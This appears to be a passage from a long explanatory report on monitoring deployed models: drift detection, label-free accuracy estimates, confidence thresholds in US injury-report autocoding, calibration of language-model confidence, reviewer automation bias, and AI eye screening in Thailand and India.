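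Retraining after an alarm worked better than retraining on fixed schedules, which ranged from every 7 days to every 60, but the main text of the article gives no figure for the advantage. It does report a gain of 0.44 in AUROC over a model that never changed, and this can't be an ordinary difference between two AUROCs. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, yet the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the main diagnosis groups. The researchers also seem to have chosen the settings using the same 18 months of data that they used to measure the result, which usually makes a method look better than it would be in future. The study gives some reason to prefer retraining after alarms to retraining on a schedule, but no reliable estimate of the benefit.

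An alarm shortens only the time it takes to notice a change, because retraining still has to wait for outcomes.

Meta used its alarms for the opposite purpose, to stop a newly retrained model from going into use. Each policy makes sense in its own setting, because a model retrained on recent records learns about the new patients if the patients have changed, but learns the fault if the sound in an app has failed. A two-sample test can raise the same alarm in either case, so someone has to examine the data feed before the organisation retrains the model.

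### Change without harm, and harm without change

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which the data clearly changed but the usual measure of performance didn't. The study used a model to detect 14 findings, such as pneumonia, in 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, near Toronto. In March 2020, patients with COVID-19 began to arrive, often with cloudy patches in both lungs, and other patients stayed away.

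The model's average AUROC stayed roughly level through the first wave. A two-sample test on the images and the model's outputs together detected the change, though with a delay. This was a false alarm if the aim was to learn whether the model still recognised the 14 findings. But COVID-19 wasn't one of the 14, so a steady AUROC couldn't show whether the model was useful for the new disease. The labels were also imperfect. Software had extracted them from radiologists' reports, so a change in how doctors wrote about their patients could have affected them.

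Averages can also hide harm. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of patients from one hospital site, measures averaged over all 14 findings moved by less than 3%. The scores for single findings moved more, but they are noisy.

Even a harmless shift can make later performance figures wrong. Suppose a hospital checks a model each month on 90 men and 10 women because 90% of its patients are men. If the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, the measured error rate is 9.2%. If the hospital's patients become 90% women, the true rate is 18.8%, but a monthly sample with the old mix will still give 9.2%. With an alarm on the inputs, the hospital would know to choose a new sample.

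Kore and colleagues also found that drift tests need a lot of data. They replaced a growing part of the sample with images of men. With 4,000 images in each group, the test detected the change once the replaced part reached 40%, but with 500 images it never detected it. A clinic that takes 20 X-rays a day would need more than six months to collect 4,000. The test's sensitivity also varied with patients' age. With 4,000 images, it detected an extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 the increase had to reach 30%.

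In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) simulated the monitoring of two commercial AI products for X-rays at two British hospital groups. Their system tracks the images, how often the AI reports each finding, and how often human readers accept its results. At one site it marked 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, and most of these had a real problem, such as a badly positioned patient, so the system is useful for reviewing individual records. The count can't be used to detect a shift, because the limit was set near the 90th percentile of the same images, and just under a tenth would exceed it whatever their quality.

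At the other site, the estimated rate at which readers accepted the AI's results rose from about 70% to just over 80% in ten sessions. Without correct answers, Luis and colleagues couldn't tell whether readers had learned when to trust the AI or had stopped checking carefully. They also lost that site's data on images and AI outputs, because the system deleted raw data after 30 days and nobody had extracted it in time. An organisation whose outcomes arrive after a year needs to keep its monitoring data for more than a year.

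The opposite problem is harm without any visible change. Suppose a music-streaming service has 1,000 subscribers. Of the 100 who didn't listen to anything last month, 60 will cancel, as will 90 of the 900 active subscribers. A model that predicts only the inactive subscribers will cancel is right about 60 + 810 = 870 people, or 87%.

Now a programming error attaches the activity figures to the wrong subscribers at random. The table still lists 100 inactive and 900 active people, and every column contains the same values as before. But a person marked inactive now has only the average 15% chance of cancelling. The model is right about 15 + 765 = 780 people, fewer than the 850 it would get right by predicting that nobody cancels. A schema check and a PSI would find nothing. Neither would a two-sample test on the predictions, because the model still predicts 100 cancellations. A check on pairs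 of columns might catch the error if activity normally correlates with another column, such as the number of saved playlists.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Several methods go further than detecting a change and try to calculate the model's current accuracy. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) explains why each works for some changes and fails for others.

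The simplest method averages the model's own confidence. In the streaming example, a calibrated model gives inactive subscribers a 60% chance of cancelling and active ones a 10% chance. Its predictions should be right for 60% of inactive subscribers and 90% of active ones, or 87% overall. The estimate assumes that the model stays calibrated. After the mix-up of subscribers, it would still be 87%, although the true accuracy had fallen to 78%.

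Importance weighting gives more weight to old records with known outcomes that resemble the current data. If 55% of subscribers are now inactive instead of 10%, each old record of an inactive subscriber counts 5.5 times and each record of an active one counts 0.5 times. The estimated accuracy is 0.55 × 60% + 0.45 × 90%, or 73.5%. The method assumes covariate shift, which means that the mix of inputs may change but the same inputs must still carry the same risk.

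That assumption is reasonable if 450 people have really stopped listening. But if their activity is missing because the software failed to join two tables, and the system filled the gaps with zeros, those people are still active and only 10% of them will cancel. The true accuracy is then 51%. Importance weighting and the model's average confidence both still give 73.5%, because they treat a corrupted record as a genuine record of a different person.

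Optimal transport in effect makes the opposite assumption, that the same kind of people are in the data and only their recorded values have changed. It pairs each current record with an old one so that the total change in the inputs is as small as possible, then gives the current record the old one's outcome. That assumption is reasonable when a join has failed, but if people have really stopped listening, the method underestimates how many will cancel.

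Leest and colleagues tested both methods on real data from a music-streaming service, using a model that predicts which subscribers will leave. They simulated a change in behaviour by adding more users with low activity, and a failed join by setting activity to zero in half the rows. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score.

| Change | Assume F1 is unchanged | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
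|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only when its assumption held. When both changes happened together, either method was worse than assuming nothing had changed. An organisation that picks a method without knowing the cause of a shift may therefore get a less accurate figure than its old benchmark.

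Their solution is to find out what happened to the records and repeat it on old data. If the software logs which joins failed, an engineer can see that failed joins removed half the activity figures. The engineer takes old records with known outcomes, sets activity to zero in a random half of them and runs the model. In the invented example, this gives the correct accuracy of 51% and shows that repairing the join would recover 36 percentage points, which helps the team decide what to fix first. If the mix of subscribers has also changed, the engineer reweights the old records as well, using columns that the fault didn't affect.

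In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, accounting for both causes generally improved the estimates of current performance and of the gain from a repair. The method depends on knowing which records a fault affected. A modern data feed can log each failed join, but an archive migrated ten years ago may have no such log.

### Alarms only for harmful shifts

A less ambitious aim is to raise an alarm when a shift has probably hurt the model, without estimating by how much. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), one of several recent attempts to improve on ordinary shift tests, criticises them for ignoring how much a change affects performance. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) summarises two other attempts. Amoukou and colleagues (2024) train a second model to estimate the first one's errors,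 and watch for a rise in the estimates. Prinster and colleagues (2025) let their monitor adapt to mild changes in the inputs so that it reacts mainly to severe ones.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, developed a test called CALD for pretrained table models such as TabPFN. CALD briefly retrains the last part of the model to predict correctly on a small set of familiar records with known outcomes, while disagreeing with its earlier predictions on the new batch. If the new records resemble the familiar ones, these goals conflict, and the model gets worse on the familiar set. If the new records are very different, the model can change its predictions on them with little loss of accuracy on the familiar set. An unusually low error on the familiar set after retraining is therefore a warning that the new records differ from the familiar ones.

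CALD decides what counts as unusually low by first repeating the procedure on batches known to be normal. With 99 such batches and an alarm set at the lowest 5% of errors, the chance of an alarm on another normal batch is at most 5% + 1/100, or 6%. This limit holds only if the settings are fixed in advance. In the main comparison, Nguyen and colleagues chose one setting using data they knew had shifted, so the limit doesn't apply to those results.

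Across 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods at detecting harmful shifts, and it gave fewer false alarms than most of them on harmless shifts. The proof behind CALD covers only extreme shifts, and its main condition failed on all ten datasets where Nguyen and colleagues checked it. In nine of the ten, though, the conflict between the two goals was weaker on shifted data, as the theory predicts.

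CALD would not help with the streaming service's mixed-up subscribers. If activity is unrelated to the other columns, the damaged batch looks exactly like a normal one, so CALD would raise an alarm at most 6% of the time, its limit on false alarms, however badly the model performed. The same reasoning applies to any method that uses only the inputs and predictions, because it must give the same result for two batches that look alike, whatever their outcomes.

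*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) removes this blind spot by combining a label-free estimate for many records with true labels for a few. Suppose the label-free estimate is that a model is right on 90% of 5,000 X-rays. Radiologists then read a random 200 of them. The estimate for those 200 is also 90%, but the model was right on only 160, or 80%. The estimate is 10 points too high for the sample, so the corrected figure for all 5,000 is about 80%. With only 200 checks, chance could still move that figure by about 3 points.

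The correction doesn't require the model to be calibrated, but the checked records have to be a random sample. If radiologists read only the images the system marked as unusual, the result describes only those images. The method works when the correct answer already exists and someone can be paid to find it, as with an X-ray or a scanned payslip, but not for a new loan.

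## Coding injury reports: sending doubtful records to people

A trained coder needs about five minutes to code a workplace injury report, so an organisation can pay for correct codes instead of waiting for them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects hundreds of thousands of reports a year, and having people code them all is expensive. Its software now codes most of them, and staff code those on which the software has low confidence. This review catches errors only if confidence falls when the text gets worse and the staff are more accurate than the software on the reports they receive.

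### From manual coding to 92% automatic

Each year the Bureau asks a sample of employers to describe injuries and illnesses at work, and it gives every case six codes. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Alexander Measure, 2017) gives a typical example. An employee with the job title "RN" strained their lower back trying to catch a patient who slipped while getting into a wheelchair. The codes are registered nurse (occupation), strain (nature of the injury), lower back (part of the body), overexertion in catching (event) and patient (source), with no secondary source.

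Coders choose from about 800 codes for occupation and 1,400 for source, and employers describe the same thing in many ways. Measure's earlier *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives* counts more than 2,000 different job titles among 10,325 injured janitors and cleaners in the 2011 survey. More than 80% of those workers had a title that contained neither "janitor" nor "cleaner". Employers also misspell words, such as "lansaper" for "landscaper" (Oh, 2024, *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*). The first round of manual coding alone took about 25,000 hours a year for 300,000 reports.

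Until the 2014 survey, staff assigned every code. The Bureau at first used machine learning only to review their work, then used it to assign some occupation codes, and gradually extended it to the other five types of code. The table shows selected years from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*, with a simple average in the last column.

| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Part | Event | Source | Secondary source | Average |
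|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 2016 | 75% | 70% | 68% | 14% | 25% | 0% | 42% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 91% | 73% | 71% | 91% | 85% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 66% | 50% | 73% | 66% |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 95% | 93% | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 81% | 84% | 79% | 81% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data* explains the two drops in automatic coding. In 2020 staff coded every report that mentioned "covid" or "corona" by hand, because the disease was new and common. The Bureau later added these cases to the training data. In 2023 it adopted a new classification of injuries and had to convert its old training codes, some of which had no clear equivalent. The figures fit this explanation. The automatic share rose for occupation codes, which were not part of the change, but fell from 95% to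 72% for the nature of the injury.

To compare the software with people, the Bureau took 1,000 reports from the 2011 survey and hid their codes. Three experts in different regions coded each report independently, and the national office settled their disagreements. Measure treated the resulting codes as correct, and the table gives the share of codes that matched them.

| Code | Staff | Logistic regression | Neural network |
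|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Nature | 80.4% | 88.3% | 91.1% |
| Part | 84.4% | 88.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 61.3% | 69.8% |
| Source | 62.8% | 66.7% | 75.8% |
| Secondary source | 79.4% | – | 85.0% |

The neural network made about 39% fewer errors than the staff, even though the staff's codes had gone through the Bureau's usual reviews and consistency checks. The network was trained on codes from the same process, but random errors across the 1.2 million training reports partly cancel out, as they did in the experiments with wrong training labels.

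These figures come from fairly clean and familiar text. The training reports were from 2011 to 2015, so the test didn't cover a later change in how employers write. In the earlier study, Measure left out the kinds of report on which a model is most likely to fail: those with no job title, those with unanswered questions about the injury, and those from Puerto Rico, which are often in Spanish.

### How a confidence threshold works

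The Bureau's software decides on each of the six codes separately, so one report can get some codes from the software and others from a person:

1. The model calculates a probability for every possible code and proposes the most likely one. The probability of that code is the model's confidence.
2. If the confidence exceeds a threshold that the Bureau set in advance, the software assigns the code.
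3. Otherwise a coder reads the report and chooses the code. If the text is too vague, the coder can call the employer. Automation has left staff more time to contact companies, according to Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019).
4. The coded reports join the training data for later versions of the model.

A higher threshold sends more reports to people and leaves fewer errors among the software's accepted codes. But people make errors too, so the highest threshold isn't the best. In *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, Measure describes how the Bureau chooses one. It tries every threshold on the 1,000 expert-coded reports, using the software's code when the software's confidence is above the threshold and the staff's code when it is below. It then picks the threshold that gives the best overall quality.

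Suppose 10,000 reports each need one code. The model is calibrated and gives 4,000 of them a confidence of 99%, another 4,000 a confidence of 95%, 1,000 a confidence of 80% and 1,000 a confidence of 50%. Reports that are hard for the model are usually harder for people as well, so suppose that staff would be right on 95%, 90%, 85% and 70% of these groups. At five minutes a report, the choices are as follows:

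| Threshold | Reports for people | Staff hours | Errors among accepted reports | Errors by people | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 940 | 0 | 940 |
| 60% | 1,000 | 83 | 440 | 300 | 740 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 167 | 240 | 450 | 690 |
| 97% | 6,000 | 500 | 40 | 850 | 890 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 833 | 0 | 1,050 | 1,050 |

Raising the threshold from 60% to 90% adds 83 hours of review and prevents 50 errors. Raising it to 97% adds another 333 hours and introduces 200 errors, because the staff code the additional reports less accurately than the model does. The 90% threshold gives the best result, with 8,000 accepted reports at 97% accuracy.

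The Bureau's real codes are probably less accurate than that, at least for events. It accepted 93% of them automatically in 2022, too many for the accepted codes to be much more accurate than the model's codes overall. The 2017 neural network was right on 69.8% of event codes, so accepting 93% of its codes would give an accuracy of at most 75%, even if all the rejected codes were wrong. The Bureau has since moved to a newer, presumably better kind of model. Even 75% would be a large improvement on the staff's 52.4%.

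Software can also handle the easy cases without a model. Pollock's *Autocoding open ended text into item codes in the CE Diary Survey* describes the Bureau's system for household spending diaries, which matches about half of the entries directly to a dictionary. A model codes much of the rest, and an estimated 10–20% of its entries go to a person.

### When the text gets worse but the confidence doesn't

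Suppose the 90% threshold is in place when a large payroll company starts using software that cuts off long answers. An employer writes, "Slipped on wet floor, grabbed the rail and strained shoulder", but the Bureau receives only "Slipped on wet floor". Most training reports with those words described a fall, so the model gives the code for a fall with 95% confidence, even though the worker didn't fall.

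If cuts like this double the error rate among the 8,000 accepted reports from 3% to 6%, those reports contain 480 errors instead of 240. The review queue still has 2,000 reports, because the threshold depends only on the stated confidence. The share of reports coded automatically also stays at 80%, so the extra errors don't show up in either figure.

Other changes do lengthen the queue. The new injury classification raised the share of codes assigned by staff from 8% in 2022 to 19% in 2023, probably because the model was less confident about codes with poor training examples. A sudden rise in the queue is therefore worth investigating, but accuracy can also fall while the queue stays the same length.

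Russ evaluated SOCcer, another program that assigns occupation codes, on 11,991 jobs from a medical study. SOCcer matched the experts' detailed code for 44.5% of them and matched more often when its score was high, so reviewers could use low scores to choose which jobs to check. It did worse on job descriptions from workplace inspections, which contained abbreviations and terms specific to one site. If the scores fall along with accuracy, such jobs go to a person and the damage is limited to extra work, but otherwise the errors enter the data unreviewed.

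Correct codes from the review queue can't show which of these is happening. In the example, every reviewed report has a confidence below 90%, so the model could be perfectly calibrated on those reports and still be wrong twice as often as expected on reports above the threshold. Someone has to take a random sample of accepted reports, code them again and compare the results with the stated confidence. A sample of 400 would normally contain about 12 errors, usually give or take 3 or 4 by chance, but about 24 if the error rate had doubled. The check takes roughly 33 hours. Measure recommends holding back such a sample and reassessing it continually.

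The check should measure the error rate separately for each confidence group. If the rate has doubled in both accepted groups, codes with a stated confidence of 95% are now right only 90% of the time. Recalibration would correct the stated confidence, and the Bureau could then choose its threshold again. But a higher threshold helps only if the human coder can do better than the model, and a coder who sees only "Slipped on wet floor" is missing the same information. Calling the employer or fixing the payroll software would recover it.

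### What language models say about their own confidence

The Bureau's model calculates its confidence as part of choosing a code, but companies that use a language model to extract fields from documents often ask it in the prompt to rate its confidence in each value from 0 to 100. The model writes that number as text, as it does the value, and nothing forces the number to match how often the model is right.

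Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, tested this at the Singapore bank OCBC with two models that read page images, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The models extracted dates, amounts, names and other fields from real invoices, artificial invoices and advertising order forms. Between 52% and 64% of the values were correct. The AUROC, here the chance that a model gave a correct value higher confidence than a wrong one, was between 0.55 and 0.74. In one case, a model confused a document's sender with its recipient and reported 95% confidence.

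Asking each model five times and counting how often the answers agreed worked no better, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.73. Repeating the question detects errors that vary between attempts, but these models often gave the same wrong value every time.

Jin and colleagues built a separate confidence score from three kinds of check. The first covers whether the print is legible and whether OCR gives the same text. The second compares the value's position on the page with its position in similar documents. The third tests the format, the arithmetic (such as whether net plus tax equals the gross amount), and whether a second model extracts the same value. A set of decision trees combines the results into a probability, and the system uses held-out documents to choose a threshold that keeps errors among approved values below a limit. The table shows how many fields the system could approve without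 review.

| Documents | Error limit | Stated confidence | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 5% | 0.1–0.3% | 28.1% |
| Real invoices | 10% | 0.1–1.6% | 49.4% |
| Artificial invoices | 5% | 0.1–1.4% | 68.4% |
| Artificial invoices | 10% | 0.1–7.0% | 72.3% |
| Advertising forms | 5% | 0.1–1.5% | 41.3% |
| Advertising forms | 10% | 0.1–2.9% | 70.8% |

With stated confidence alone, people would have had to check almost everything. The combined score is far better, but a 10% error limit still allows one approved value in ten to be wrong, which is a lot for an invoice. The decision trees were also trained on labelled documents from the same collections as the test documents. The error limit is reliable only while new documents resemble the held-back ones, so a batch of faded scans would require a new check. Both models are small, and the stated confidence of stronger models may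 be more accurate.

Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, also relies on disagreement, by having a language model read each document in two ways. One tends to invent values for fields that are absent or ambiguous, and the other tends to miss fields that are hard to see. A missing field should be left blank rather than guessed, so a conflict between the two readings is a useful warning. Combining these conflicts with other signals produced a group of high-confidence values that were 99.1% accurate, compared with about 73% for all values.

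The problem extends beyond invoices. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) tested language models on deciding which scientific papers belonged in a literature review. Models that found nearly all the relevant papers often had some of the worst calibration, so a team that chose a model by how many relevant papers it found could easily end up with unreliable confidence figures. Having a second model criticise the first's decisions improved calibration considerably, even when it found few additional papers.

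*Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) measured the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy when it used patient records to work out the sequence of treatments each patient had received. Expected calibration error groups outputs by stated confidence and averages the difference between that confidence and the share of outputs that were correct. It was 0.278 for the model's own confidence, so the stated confidence was off by about 28 percentage points on average. When this confidence was used to select patients for review, people checked many whom the model had already classified correctly.

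In the same study, a calibrated score used to choose patients for review also gave a close estimate of the errors left among unreviewed patients. Such an estimate comes from averaging the confidence, as in the streaming example, and has the same weakness. After the payroll company's change, the estimate for the 8,000 accepted injury reports would still be 240 errors, although the true number was 480. The estimate therefore needs the same checks on accepted records as the confidence itself.

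### How well people check a suggestion

Even experts often disagree about the right code. When the Bureau's regional experts coded the 1,000 test reports, pairs of them agreed on average only 70.4% of the time. Some reports have no obvious answer, however careful the coder is. A job title of "firefighter/paramedic", for example, could belong under either occupation.

Reviewers often see the model's answer before they give their own, which can make them less critical. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 2,784 people recruited online. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value supposedly from an AI, and had to say whether the value was correct. The researchers had chosen the values themselves and planted several kinds of error.

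| Error in the suggested value | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits or spelling | 82% |
| Value from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Value that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

People were good at spotting values that didn't match the table, but poor at spotting matching values that were the wrong ones to report. Injury coding depends heavily on rules about what to report, such as when a slip counts as a fall. The Bureau's coders have training that these participants lacked, so they should catch more errors.

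Everyone in the experiment saw a suggestion, so the low figure could be due to the difficulty of the task as much as to trust in the AI. Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through than the other half, which is more direct evidence that people take shortcuts. Their overall accuracy was no worse, because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions.

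People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, while sceptics caught more but also rejected more correct values. Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, so showing reviewers a few mistakes at the start may not make them more careful later.

In the injury example, the model's first choice is wrong for 700 of the 2,000 reports in the queue. If staff saw the model's choice before coding each report and caught 82% of the errors, 126 would remain. If they caught only 31%, 483 would remain, more than the 450 errors they make when they code the reports without help. These figures ignore correct codes that staff change by mistake. Showing staff the model's suggestions could therefore save a lot of work on obvious slips and still make the results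 worse on reports that require judgement.

There is less evidence about the effect of long queues on reviewers. TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* (2026) mainly warns that AI produces more work than people can inspect, so reviewers approve it without looking. This is the opinion of one security executive and a journalist, not a measurement. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied more on an AI's suggestion when they had less time. In their own study, people spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest, but time spent was hardly related to accuracy.

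If the queue outgrows the staff, lowering the threshold may be better than rushing the reviews. In the example, lowering it from 90% to 60% halves the queue and adds 50 errors. Rushing through all 2,000 reports would add 100 errors if it reduced the staff's accuracy by 5 percentage points, and those errors would not show up in the statistics.

### Blind coding and planted records

One way to limit deference is to show the suggestion only after the reviewer has chosen a code. Kaplan (2021), in *Note to Reviewer*, describes a Bureau plan to test this on 24 fictional injury reports per person. Some participants would see the software's codes before choosing and others afterwards, with a chance to change their minds. According to the plan, people who see a suggestion first may accept it uncritically, while those who see it afterwards may abandon a correct answer of their own. The study would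 also test the effect of showing probabilities, and of describing the software as highly accurate or as prone to mistakes.

Blind double coding avoids the problem by showing coders no suggestion. Two people code the same report independently, and a third settles any disagreement. In the example, staff get 22.5% of the queue wrong. If two coders made their errors independently, both would be wrong on about 100 of the 2,000 reports, compared with 450 errors for one coder. They would also disagree on at least 700 reports, which the third person would have to read. The second round of coding alone takes another 167 hours. The reduction in errors would be smaller in practice, because an ambiguous or cut-off report can mislead both coders in the same way.

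That expense is easier to justify for a small sample than for the whole queue. Supervisors can also plant reports with known codes among the ordinary ones and track how many each reviewer codes correctly. If accuracy on the planted reports falls as the queue grows, the reviewers have too much work.

The regular check on accepted reports needs blind coding most. Suppose the error rate has doubled, from 12 errors to 24 in a sample of 400 accepted reports. If the checkers can see the model's codes and catch only 31% of the errors, they will report about 7. That is below the 12 the Bureau would expect from its blind-coded baseline, so the model would appear to have improved.

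## Eye screening in Thailand and India: rejected images and sampled checks of live performance

When the Bureau of Labor Statistics' software is unsure about an injury report, a coder can take over. But when Google's model for diabetic eye disease couldn't read a photograph taken at a small clinic in Thailand without an eye doctor, the patient might have to miss a day's work and travel to a distant clinic. The model is one of the few AI systems with published figures for both the share of inputs it rejected and its accuracy after launch.

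### A benchmark of readable photographs

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors call this damage diabetic retinopathy and grade it as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Early treatment greatly reduces the risk of blindness, so screening programmes photograph the retinas of people with diabetes and refer those with signs of disease to an eye doctor.

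*Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) introduced Google's model for grading these photographs. *Replication study* (2018), which tried to reproduce the work, reports that ophthalmologists had first graded every photograph for image quality and disease. The model had an AUROC of 0.991 on one set of test photographs, according to a 2026 review in *Retinal Physician*.

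The model also did well on photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, it detected 97% of cases of moderate or worse retinopathy, while human graders detected 74%. Its specificity was 96%, slightly below the graders' 98%. But all 25,326 photographs in that test were clear enough to grade, so the test left out the ones most likely to cause trouble in a clinic. Such photographs are common. *Replication study* cites an estimate that a quarter of the photographs in one public collection are ungradable.

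### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes, and specialists elsewhere judge the images. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) found in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* that nurses typically emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks, then waited another week or two for the results. The model could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

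The researchers visited 11 clinics over eight months, where they interviewed nurses and watched them use the model. The model rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and some pictures were blurred or had dark areas. Retinal Physician reports that between 8% and 39% of images were rejected in Thailand. If that range is for different clinics, local conditions such as lighting made a large difference.

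At first, the study's rules sent every patient with an ungradable photograph to an ophthalmologist, which meant another day off work and a trip that was hard without a car. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no disease in a rejected photograph, and some spent time retaking or editing it. Slow internet connections added to the delays, with each upload taking 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

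The researchers then changed the rules so that eye specialists looked at each ungradable photograph together with the patient's medical records and decided whether the trip was necessary (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This record-level review removed some needless journeys without changing the model.

Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, argues that nurses and patients could have pointed out these problems if Google had involved them before deployment. Testing the model on 200 of a clinic's ordinary photographs would also have helped. If the true rejection rate was 21%, the measured rate would typically have been off by only about 3 percentage points.

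### Refusing a photograph or risking a wrong answer

Rejecting poor photographs prevents some wrong answers but sends more healthy people to a doctor. Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 patients, 100 of whom need treatment. Two hundred of the photographs are poor, including those of 20 patients who need treatment. On clear photographs, the model detects 95% of patients who need treatment and wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients. On poor ones, it detects 70% and wrongly flags 15%.

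A specialist can judge half of the poor photographs. Among those 100 patients, she finds nine of the ten who need treatment and wrongly refers nine of the 90 who don't. She refers everyone whose photograph she can't judge. The clinic could follow any of these rules:

| Rule for poor photographs | Patients with missed disease | Unnecessary trips | Photographs for the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
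| The model answers anyway | 10 | 63 | 0 |
| The clinic refers every patient | 4 | 216 | 0 |
| The specialist looks first | 5 | 135 | 200 |

Compared with letting the model answer, automatic referral finds six more patients who need treatment and causes 153 more unnecessary trips. The benefit is smaller if some patients don't make the trip. Having a specialist look first prevents over half of the additional trips and misses only one more patient, but it requires specialists' time, which is scarce in Thailand.

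Accuracy can fall sharply on poor photographs. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested another company's model, built on hospital photographs of dilated pupils, in a house-to-house survey in India. Field workers with little training had photographed 20,489 eyes with a handheld camera, without dilating the pupils. The model flagged only 63% of the eyes that needed referral, and only 30% of the eyes it flagged actually needed it. It also accepted about 35% of the ungradable photographs, so a quality filter can fail on unfamiliar pictures too.

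Developers can instead train a model on the kind of photograph it will receive. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* did this with pictures that field workers in India had taken of 16,247 eyes. The model had 94% sensitivity and 96% specificity. The comparison is rough, because the researchers developed and tested this model on the same collection, but it suggests that much of the other model's loss came from a mismatch with its training data rather than from information missing in the pictures.

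Rejections are also useful for monitoring. If a clinic normally rejects 21 of its 100 daily photographs, 40 rejections in a day would be a clear reason to check the camera and lighting. But a steady rejection rate, like the length of the injury coders' queue, doesn't show that the accepted photographs are graded correctly.

### A specialist behind every image

In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The model gave its result during the visit, and a regional retina specialist then read every photograph as a safety measure. A separate panel of specialists provided the correct answers used to measure the accuracy of the model and the regional specialists.

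| Vision-threatening disease | Model | Specialists reading each image |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Precision | 79.2% | 75.6% |

In the study, 31.5% of patients were referred, including people with ungradable photographs or poor eyesight as well as those with signs of disease.

The specialists missed more disease than the model did. Among 1,000 patients with vision-threatening disease, the model would miss 86 and the specialists 152, so the model must have found at least 66 cases that the specialists missed. If the clinics had measured the model's accuracy against the specialists' readings, they would have counted those cases as false positives.

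A second reader can still improve safety if the clinic refers every patient that either the model or the specialist flags. But this adds false positives, and having specialists read every image takes the time the model was meant to save them.

*Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), Yuan and Lee's comment on the study, points out that Thailand's usual graders aren't retina specialists, so a routine programme might not get the same results. Yuan and Lee also consider the expected savings in staff time unproven, and note that finding more disease helps only if patients can get treatment.

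### 4,537 photographs from 600,000 patients

In India, the model had screened more than 600,000 patients before its developers published a large check of its performance in use. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,537 photographs, one per patient, taken at 45 sites of the Aravind Eye Hospitals network between January 2019 and July 2023.

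The check worked as follows:

1. About once a quarter, the researchers drew around 400 photographs at random from everything the model had graded for all its users. The published results cover those from Aravind, the largest user.
2. Three ophthalmologists from a pool of 20 in the United States graded each photograph and settled their disagreements. The study left out photographs on which they couldn't agree.
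3. The researchers compared these grades with the model's.

The graders found 596 photographs, or 13.1%, ungradable for retinopathy. The model rejected 947, or 20.9%, so it must have rejected at least 351 that the graders could read. Google had made the filter strict to protect the accuracy of the grades that followed. Staff could take up to three pictures of each eye and, if none was usable, dilate the pupils with drops and try again. They referred patients who still had an ungradable eye.

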